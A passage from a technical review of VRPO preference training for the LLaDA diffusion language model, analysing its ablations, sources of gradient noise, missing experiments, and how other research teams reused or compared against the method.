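| AlignBench | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| MT-Bench | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Average of the first six | +0.25 | +0.50 | +2.17 | +2.92 |

Naive ELBO-DPO already provides a little under half of the gain on GSM8K and Arena-Hard, the most advertised results, and most of the gain on AlignBench. On IFEval and HumanEval it provides none, and VRPO accounts for the whole improvement. Variance reduction therefore accounts for a little over half of the 4.7-point gain on GSM8K.

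Nearly three quarters of the average gain comes from the extra copies, which multiply the computation by eight. That share includes the benefit of good allocation, because the eight copies are at eight different timesteps.

How the gain is divided among the steps depends on the order in which they are added. Mask sharing appears to contribute more than twice as much if it is added at four copies. The figure for extra copies is also inflated because the published run was lucky, and using the mean of the three seeds would reduce it from 2.17 to about 1.6.

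### Why a thousandfold change in variance moves the scores so little

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that sharp drops in variance do not always bring large gains on benchmarks. Their main explanation is that VRPO improves only optimization, meaning how well training minimizes its loss, while benchmark scores also depend on generalization, meaning how well the trained model carries over to other tasks.

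This explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to see which result would have contradicted it, because a rise in scores is credited to better optimization and the lack of one is attributed to generalization. It would help to score all the finished policies on the same unseen preference pairs, a test that Zhu and colleagues do not report. If the separate-mask model ranked those pairs much worse than the 4 × 1 model, the noise did harm optimization and the benchmarks did not detect it. If it ranked them equally well, the noise did little harm.

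They also suggest that turning off mask sharing may expose the model to "a broader diversity of data patterns". This seems unlikely, because the policy trains on 2n masked texts per pair with or without mask sharing. Separate masks raise the total from 2n to 4n, but the additional texts go only to the reference, which is frozen. A larger budget does give the policy more varied texts, so diversity might explain part of the benefit of eight copies, but not why a model without mask sharing would do well.

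#### Noise that only reaches the weight

A better explanation is that noise from the reference affects the gradient only through a pair's weight σ(−ŝ), which lies between 0 and 1, so the damage is limited. If all 350,000 pairs had a true score of 0, the noise measured with separate masks would reduce them to the equivalent of about 178,000 equally weighted pairs. Noise with a standard deviation of 10, which has about a twentieth of the variance, would already reduce them to 190,000, so adding more noise beyond that point does little further harm.

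Using fewer copies also adds noise that changes the direction of the update and that mask sharing cannot remove. Jindal and colleagues call it score-gradient noise.

One comparison in the ablations distinguishes between score variance and gradient variance as explanations for the gain. The four-copy model with separate masks has about 50 times the score variance of the one-copy model with shared masks, so it should do worse if score variance determines performance. Instead, it does better on eight of the nine benchmarks, all except HumanEval. Its gradient variance is slightly lower, which is consistent with the gradient variance explanation, but it also took four times the computation.

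The other runs do not distinguish between the explanations. Among the five models with shared masks, the average gain always falls as score variance rises, and ranking the models by gradient variance gives almost the same order. Zhu and colleagues correctly describe a "strong empirical correlation" between their techniques and lower variance. Variance is less closely linked to benchmark results, and gradient variance predicts those results better than score variance does.

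The explanation based on gradient variance also has a weakness. Using four maskings at one timestep cut the gradient variance to about a third of its value with one masked copy, but the average score hardly changed. Either the run was unlucky, or gradient noise in one layer of the network is a poor predictor of what the model learns.

#### Pairs that keep pushing

Noise in the weights averages out only while the policy has no preference between the two responses. A pair with a true score of 3 should have a weight of 0.05, but with the noise measured for separate masks, its average weight is 0.47. The pair therefore pushes the policy about ten times as hard as it should, long after the policy has learned the preference.

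This could move the policy further from LLaDA than VRPO does. Creative writing makes up 35% of the training pairs and code only 5%, so moving further might improve chat answers but worsen programming. The separate-mask model fits this explanation, with the best Arena-Hard score and the worst HumanEval score. But naive ELBO-DPO has even noisier scores, so it should show the same pattern more strongly, and it reached only 11.9 on Arena-Hard. The explanation remains a guess until someone measures how far each policy moved.

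#### Variation between pairs

Even with perfect ELBO estimates, the gradient would be noisy, because each batch contains different preference pairs and the gradient differs between pairs. Zhu and colleagues measured the noise from masking by repeating calculations on the same pairs, which excludes this variation. If the variation between pairs is much larger than the masking noise, removing the masking noise changes little. They could compare the two using the gradients they already computed.

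### Missing runs

In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the ablations validate that their techniques "are necessary for effective preference optimization". In the published version, they wrote of an "essential role" instead. Both claims are stronger than single runs can support, since the four-copy model without mask sharing still beats LLaDA on seven of the nine benchmarks, ties with it on MT-Bench, and does worse only on HumanEval (47.0 against 49.4).

 

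The most obvious gap is the lack of repeated seeds. The full method has three runs, but naive ELBO-DPO and every ablation have only one. If training time scales with the budget, two more seeds for the four-copy and one-copy models, including naive ELBO-DPO, would take about 1,800 GPU hours, or four to five times the GPU time needed to train LLaDA 1.5 once. Repeating only the two one-copy models would take about 200 hours and would show whether mask sharing helps at the smallest budget.

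No experiment compares naive ELBO-DPO with VRPO at equal computation. Naive ELBO-DPO could make eight passes over the data at a lower learning rate, with one freshly masked copy of each answer per pass. The policy would still train on eight copies of each answer, but over eight updates instead of one. If this matched LLaDA 1.5, the benefit of eight copies would come mostly from more computation, and averaging them before the sigmoid would matter little. If it fell short, the likely reason would be the bias from noisy weights, which extra passes do not remove. There is also no run with eight copies and separate masks, so the benefit of sharing masks at LLaDA 1.5's budget is unknown.

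Finally, Zhu and colleagues did not train a model on the added instruction-training loss alone, and they do not say whether the naive and ablation runs included this loss. If all of these runs did, its effect cancels out in comparisons between them, but it could account for some of the improvement credited to naive ELBO-DPO.

The effect of the instruction loss could be substantial or negligible, depending on whether the loss is divided by the length of the answer, which the paper does not state. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the ELBO of the better answer with a strength of β times the weight, or 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the instruction loss is the undivided negative ELBO of the same answer, its weight of 0.05 makes it half as strong, and unlike the DPO push, it does not fade as the policy learns the pair. If it is divided by length, it is about 400 times weaker than the DPO push for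 a 200-token answer and would hardly matter.

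## Tests and reuse by other research teams

Between September 2025 and February 2026, at least five other teams used ELBO-based preference training. Bie and colleagues made it a late stage in building LLaDA2.0, and Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFA-2*, did the same for a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Jindal and colleagues, at LinkedIn, changed the loss to train models on ratings of single answers. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AR-MAP*, and Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, proposed rival methods and trained VRPO models for comparison. The *A2D* method is meant to make models refuse harmful requests.

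The table compares the settings of four of these projects with those of LLaDA 1.5.

| Team | Starting model | Preference data | Copies per ELBO | Masks shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (LLaDA 1.5) | LLaDA 8B | 350,000 pairs | 8 | yes |
| Bie and colleagues | 16B and 100B models converted from left-to-right models | 1.5 million pairs | 1 | not stated |
| Zhou and colleagues | LLaDA 8B with an audio encoder | about 3,000 pairs | 4 | yes |
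| Jindal and colleagues | LLaDA 8B | 13,500 rated answers, or 61,100 pairs split into single answers | 8 or 4 | yes |
| Lin and colleagues (VRPO baseline) | SDAR 8B and Dream 7B | 10,000 public samples, plus mathematics problems | 8 | yes |

### A stage in larger systems

LLaDA2.0 writes in blocks of 32 tokens, and Bie and colleagues adapted the ELBO to this. If every masking probability t is equally likely, their bound is

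$$B_{\mathrm{block}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, y_t}\!\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in \text{block } k} \mathbf{1}[y_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\, \log p_\theta\big(y^i \mid x,\, y_{<k},\, y_{t,k}\big)\right]$$

The answer has K blocks. The finished text of the blocks before block k is y_{<k}, and the masked version of block k is y_{t,k}. The network predicts each masked token from the prompt, the finished earlier blocks and the visible tokens in the same block, without using later blocks.

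Unlike LLaDA 1.5's ELBO, this bound matches how the model decodes, because only the order inside each block is random.

Allowing fewer orders can widen the gap between the bound and the log-probability. If the four-token example is split into the blocks "It is" and "in France", and the second block is treated as hidden while the model writes the first, the reference's gap on "It is in France" shrinks from 0.039 to 0.015. But the policy's gap on "It is in Spain" grows from 0.62 to 0.91. The policy has learned to avoid "Spain" when it writes the country last, and the split raises the share of permitted orders in which the country comes last from a quarter to half.

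Bie and colleagues do not explicitly adopt any of VRPO's three techniques. They estimate each ELBO from a single Monte Carlo sample, so they do not increase the sampling budget and have no samples to allocate across timesteps. They do not say whether the policy and the reference share masks, which matters a great deal with only one sample. They set β to 0.1, half of LLaDA 1.5's value, which quarters the score variance. If the noise in LLaDA2.0 resembled the noise measured on LLaDA 8B, the score variance would be about 11 with shared masks and about 2,200 without them.

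In the instruction training before DPO, Bie and colleagues used two techniques to lower variance. They kept the masking probability t away from 0 and 1, and they masked each answer twice with complementary masks. Complementary masks require two samples, so they cannot be used with a single-sample ELBO. Limiting t would still help by capping the weight 1/t, but Bie and colleagues do not say whether they also did this during DPO.

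Using one copy per ELBO lets a team train on more pairs with the same computation. If both teams went through their pairs once, LLaDA2.0's 1.5 million pairs took about 6 million network passes, and LLaDA 1.5's 350,000 pairs took about 11 million. Each new pair brings new masks as well as a new preference, so training on more pairs with fewer copies may be sensible. Nobody has compared this with training on fewer pairs with more copies on the same model.

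LLaDA2.0's results don't show whether DPO improved the models, because Bie and colleagues don't report scores from before and after DPO. The finished 100B model averages 73.2 over 47 benchmarks, close to the 73.6 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a left-to-right model. The 16B model improved from 54.7 in its preview version to 64.3 in the final release, but it is unclear whether preference training contributed.

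Zhou and colleagues followed VRPO more closely. They connected LLaDA 8B to a speech encoder through two small adapters and trained the system in four stages, with VRPO as the last. They drew four masked copies per ELBO, used VRPO's allocation rule, and applied the same masks to the policy and the reference. Altogether they updated about 1.1% of the parameters.

Zhou and colleagues built artificial preference pairs with a language model. Given a question about a recording and a reference answer, the model wrote a fluent answer with a subtle mistake, such as the wrong gender of a speaker or the wrong rhythm. They kept only the pairs in which the reference answer was clearly better. As with "It is in France" and "It is in Spain", most of the useful signal in such pairs comes from a few words.

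DIFFA-2 scored 60.5 on MMSU, a test of understanding speech, compared with 56.0 for its predecessor and 59.3 for Kimi-Audio, the best other open model of similar size in the comparison. On the smaller test set of MMAU, which also covers music and other sounds, it scored 69.6 and its predecessor 49.7. These gains come from the whole system, which also has a larger encoder, far more instruction data, and a language model that is no longer frozen. The VRPO stage used only about 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the number used for LLaDA 1.5, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 20-point gain on MMAU.

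### Learning from ratings of single answers

Many products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for left-to-right models, learns from such ratings. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Jindal and colleagues adapted KTO to diffusion models and call their version ELBO-KTO.

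For each rated answer they estimate a margin, which is the policy's ELBO minus the reference's:

$$\hat{r}_i = \hat{B}_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss on a batch of m answers is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta\, g_i\,(\hat{r}_i - \hat{b})\big)\Big), \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{r}_j$$

Here g_i is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. The weights λ_i can make one kind of answer count more, but Jindal and colleagues set them all to 1 in their main experiments. The loss falls when a good answer's margin rises above the batch average or a bad answer's margin drops below it.

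In the earlier example, the margin of "It is in France" is 0.39 and the margin of "It is in Spain" is −0.47. If these two answers form a batch, their average margin is −0.04, and each answer's margin is 0.43 away from it, on the correct side. With β = 0.2, the loss is 0.48, down from 0.50 at the start of training.

The batch average b̂, called the baseline, replaces a quantity that is hard to compute for diffusion models. Ordinary KTO measures each margin from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between policy and reference on that prompt. Estimating this divergence for a diffusion model would require generating new answers and scoring them with more ELBOs, while the batch average needs no extra network passes. The average also reintroduces comparison, since it measures each answer against unrelated answers to other prompts, so even in a batch of only good answers, some must fall below it.

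#### Noise in the KTO loss

Jindal and colleagues bound the effect of the random masks with one number, the average variance of the centred margins over a batch. If V_r is the variance of one margin and C_r is the covariance between the margins of two different answers, this number is

$$\Psi = \frac{m-1}{m}\,(V_r - C_r)$$

The function σ(βu) has a slope of at most β/4. When all λ_i equal 1, the bias of the loss is therefore at most (β/4)√Ψ and its variance at most (β/4)²Ψ. The proof follows the same steps as the proof of the VRPO bounds. A larger budget, one copy per timestep and mask sharing all lower V_r, so the argument for using these techniques with pairs also applies to single ratings.

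KTO applies a sigmoid to the score, though, while DPO applies a log-sigmoid, so noise affects the two losses differently. When the true score is 0, symmetric noise leaves the average KTO loss at exactly 0.5, because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1. The DPO loss lacks this symmetry, so noise raises its average. This makes a KTO loss curve easier to interpret, although heavy noise still weakens the gradient.

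Jindal and colleagues also prove that the batch average, b̂, is the best baseline among those that are the same for the whole batch. Any other such baseline b makes Ψ larger by Var(b − b̂). With independent masks and their batch size of 8, however, subtracting the average lowers the variance of each score by only an eighth.

In their experiments the baseline helped much more than that, raising the win rate by 9.3, 5.3 and 7.3 points in three pairs of runs with different learning rates and values of β. Mask noise can hardly explain gains this large. A more likely reason, which they also give, is that centring keeps the scores where the sigmoid is steep. If training shifts every margin in the same direction, scores without a baseline move into the flat part of the sigmoid and the gradient shrinks.

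#### Training and cost

They trained on two public datasets, both derived from preference pairs. For kto-mix-14k, which has about 13,500 rated answers for training, they used eight masked copies per ELBO with β = 0.1. For UltraFeedback-Binary, they split 61,100 pairs into separate good and bad answers and used four copies with β = 0.2. Neither dataset contains ratings collected without a comparison, which are the kind of data the method is meant for.

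Jindal and colleagues ran the reference model over all the answers before training, stored its ELBO estimates, and used the same masks for the policy during training. This preserves the benefit of mask sharing and frees the memory that a second 8B model would occupy. On kto-mix-14k, running the reference model took about 37 minutes and training took 172 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 28 GPU hours in total. The masks would repeat if training went over the data more than once, but they made a single pass.

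ELBO-KTO is reported to need half the network passes of DPO. This is true per training example, but a DPO example is a preference pair containing two answers, so both methods use the same number of passes per answer.

#### Adjusted win rates

To measure the result, Jindal and colleagues had the trained model and LLaDA 8B answer the same test prompts, and asked GPT-4o-mini which answer was better. Judge models often prefer whichever answer comes first or second, so it judged every pair in both orders. A model wins a prompt only if it is preferred in both orders, and everything else counts as a tie. The adjusted win rate gives half a point for each tie:

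$$\text{adjusted win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

Two equally good models would each score 50%. Jindal and colleagues do not publish the number of ties, so a score of 66% could mean 45 wins, 13 losses and 42 ties in 100 prompts, or 32 wins, no losses and 68 ties.

| Answers compared with LLaDA 8B's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
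|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| The dataset's good answers | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| The dataset's bad answers | 47.3 | 40.0 |

The 90% intervals for ELBO-KTO are 63.7 to 68.0 on the first dataset and 60.9 to 63.7 on the second. They account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. With GPT-4.1-mini as a second judge, the results were 63.8 and 62.2. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they could agree because of a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

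ELBO-KTO clearly beat LLaDA 1.5 on the first dataset. On the second, its 2-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors if both models' scores are equally uncertain. ELBO-KTO also had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Jindal and colleagues concede that the comparison is not like for like but still conclude that their approach "can be more sample-efficient". To show that, they would have to train VRPO on the same data.

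They also compared models trained on different mixtures of good and bad answers. Removing good answers hurt performance much more than removing bad ones. This fits the worry that lowering the ELBO of a bad answer does not reliably lower its probability, but the evidence is weak because earlier work on KTO reported the same asymmetry.

The model trained on UltraFeedback-Binary solved 82.8% of the problems in the GSM8K benchmark, up from 79.5%. This is a gain of 43 questions, about twice the standard error. Scores on MMLU and GPQA rose by less than a point, the HellaSwag score fell by 0.8 points, and HumanEval stayed at 70 of 164 problems. LLaDA 1.5 shows a similar pattern, with a solid gain on school mathematics and little clear change on other benchmarks, even though the two teams used different data and losses.

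These experiments isolate the effect of preference training, because the starting model and decoding settings are the same on both sides of the comparison. They do not show how much variance reduction contributed, because every run used VRPO's techniques, and Jindal and colleagues did not vary the budget or turn off mask sharing.

### Outside tests of the LLaDA 1.5 weights

Jindal and colleagues used the released weights and had no stake in a high score, so the win rates of 57.2 and 60.3 are an independent check on LLaDA 1.5 itself. They support the claim that LLaDA 1.5 gives better answers in conversation than LLaDA.

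Jeung and colleagues, at Yonsei University, also ran both models, as starting points for their safety method. They report averages over groups of benchmarks.

| Model | General ability | Mathematics | Coding | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 66.6 | 41.4 | 32.6 | 60.2 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 32.0 | 58.4 |

The last column is the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, averaged over five kinds of test, so lower is better. LLaDA 1.5 gained 5.5 points in mathematics but did not improve in general ability or coding. Zhu and colleagues had reported small gains in coding, but they had tuned the decoding settings separately for each model.

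Preference training barely changed the safety score, which is unsurprising because safety pairs made up at most 2% of the training data. Jeung and colleagues also used 150 harmful prompts to compare LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 with the base model, which had no instruction training. Both models' predictions differed strongly from the base model's in the first steps of writing an answer and much less in later steps, regardless of the order in which tokens were filled in.

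### VRPO as a rival's baseline

#### Refusing harmful requests

VRPO does better with safety-focused data. Jeung and colleagues applied it to three models and compared it with two simpler kinds of fine-tuning and with their own method, A2D. A2D trains the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position inside harmful text.

| Average rate of harmful answers | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream 7B |
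|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60 | 58 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 52 | 50 | 36 |
| VRPO | 22 | 49 | 23 |
| A2D | 7 | 9 | 3 |

VRPO came second on all three models, although on LLaDA 1.5 it beat refusal fine-tuning by only one point. VRPO changed scores for general ability, mathematics and coding by at most one point each, while refusal fine-tuning lowered mathematics scores by 4 to 10 points. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

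A2D may lead partly because it gives the model a definite target. DPO lowers the ELBO of a harmful answer, which trains the model to avoid that answer's tokens at each masked position without specifying what to write there. The large difference between LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 is harder to explain, because their starting rates were two points apart, yet VRPO lowered one by 39 points and the other by 10. Teams reusing VRPO can expect the result to depend on the starting model.

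Jeung and colleagues ran the VRPO baseline themselves. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained with naive ELBO-DPO, so it shows what the complete method can do for safety but not how much variance reduction contributes.

#### Borrowing weights from a left-to-right model

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, try to avoid noisy ELBOs altogether. Many diffusion language models start from a left-to-right model and keep its architecture. SDAR 8B comes from Qwen3 8B, and Dream 7B from Qwen2.5 7B. Lin and colleagues apply ordinary DPO to the left-to-right parent, where the likelihoods are exact, and add the resulting change in the weights to the diffusion model:

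$$W_{\mathrm{new}} = W_{\mathrm{diffusion}} + \gamma\,\big(W_{\mathrm{parent}}^{\mathrm{DPO}} - W_{\mathrm{parent}}\big)$$

They argue that the factor γ has to be larger than 1 because converting the parent into a diffusion model changes its weights far more than DPO does, so a small addition would have little effect. To choose γ, they increase it step by step and measure how often the merged model ranks the better answer above the worse one on 4,096 training pairs, stopping when this share falls.

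For the comparison, Lin and colleagues used all of VRPO's techniques, with eight timesteps, one copy at each, and shared masks. Other settings differ from LLaDA 1.5's. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters (small add-on matrices) instead of all the weights, made three passes over the data instead of one, and used a batch size of 32. They also included SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model.

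| Benchmark | SDAR 8B | DPO | SimPO | VRPO | AR-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| MATH500 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 59.4 | 66.3 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.3 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 31.3 | 59.5 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 41.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 68.1 | 73.6 |
| Average | 57.1 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 72.2 |

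AR-MAP scores highest on five of the six tests and VRPO on GSM8K. The margins on mathematics, IFEval and TruthfulQA are about a point or less. AR-MAP's lead comes mostly from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of user requests for which GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. On Dream 7B, AR-MAP also scores higher than VRPO on Arena-Hard, 84.6 to 81.8, but slightly lower than plain DPO on GSM8K, 82.4 to 82.8.

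The table's comparison of DPO and VRPO is more direct evidence about variance reduction. VRPO scores 3.6 points higher on average, and its lead is 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on Arena-Hard. In mathematics, it answers about 15 more questions correctly on GSM8K and 2 more on MATH500. It does slightly worse than DPO on IFEval. With Dream 7B, VRPO beats DPO by more than 10 points on Arena-Hard.

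Lin and colleagues' comparison of VRPO with plain DPO would be the best outside evidence for VRPO's techniques if it were clear that the DPO row is naive ELBO-DPO. They do not state how many masked copies it used or whether it shared masks. In the main text, they also write the diffusion version of the DPO loss using the log of a ratio of two ELBOs, although an ELBO is already on a log scale. The appendix correctly gives VRPO's loss as a difference. If their code for plain DPO followed the main text, part of VRPO's advantage comes from that mistake.

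Zhu and colleagues saw their largest improvements over naive ELBO-DPO on IFEval and HumanEval, but here most of the gain came from the chat tests and none from IFEval. Without repeated runs, neither team can tell whether the difference comes from the models, the data or chance.

SimPO has the lowest average of the trained models. It has no reference model, so it cannot cancel noise by using the same masks for both models, which may have lowered its score. But it also optimizes a different quantity, so its low score is only weak evidence that sharing masks helps.

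The judging rule makes the chat results hard to compare with those in other papers. GPT-4o-mini rates both answers from 1 to 10, and the model wins if its rating is higher than or equal to the opponent's, whereas Jindal and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Lin and colleagues describe the opponent as the model before training. Untrained Dream 7B scores 52.8 and 55.0, about what a model should get against itself, but untrained SDAR scores only 31.3 and 41.1. Either SDAR faced a different opponent or the order of the answers influenced the judge. The differences between columns are still meaningful if the opponent stayed the same.

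AR-MAP is also sensitive to γ. On SDAR, its GSM8K score drops from 90.8 to 60.4 when γ rises from 2 to 3, while its chat scores are highest at γ = 4. Lin and colleagues use 2 for mathematics, 3 for IFEval and TruthfulQA, and 4 for chat. With γ = 2 throughout, AR-MAP would average 69.2, slightly below VRPO. Using separate values is fair to VRPO if they also trained a separate VRPO model for each goal, as their description of the data suggests.

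The AR-MAP paper states that VRPO sacrifices "inference efficiency", but VRPO needs its extra copies only during training. A model trained with eight copies generates text as fast as one trained with a single copy. AR-MAP does reduce the computation needed for preference training, provided that a suitable parent model exists. LLaDA 8B has none, because Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch.

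### Replication and released code

None of these five teams could repeat the LLaDA 1.5 training run, because its 350,000 preference pairs are private. Jeung and colleagues also noted in September 2025 that the alignment pipelines of LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream were not public, so they had to add their safety training to finished models.

Lin and colleagues came closest to testing VRPO against ordinary ELBO-based DPO, on two models that Zhu and colleagues had not used. None of these five papers is a direct replication, though other teams may have run one since.

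More code is available than in May 2025. Jindal and colleagues released their implementation of ELBO-KTO, which they say includes multi-copy ELBO estimates and shared masks. Turning it into VRPO would mainly require replacing the loss and loading answers in pairs. Lin and colleagues published the code for AR-MAP, and Zhou and colleagues released the training and inference code for DIFFA-2, whose last training stage is VRPO. Bie and colleagues did their post-training with dFactory, an open collection of training recipes for diffusion language models, but they do not say whether it includes their DPO stage.

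A useful replication would take little compute. Zhu and colleagues also trained on Math Step DPO 10K, which is public. At the speed of their main run, training one VRPO model on its 10,000 pairs would take about 12 GPU hours, and a naive model less than 2. Training each method with ten random seeds would take about 130 GPU hours, a third of the time used for the original training run, and would show whether the 1.7-point gap they found between the methods on GSM8K is real.
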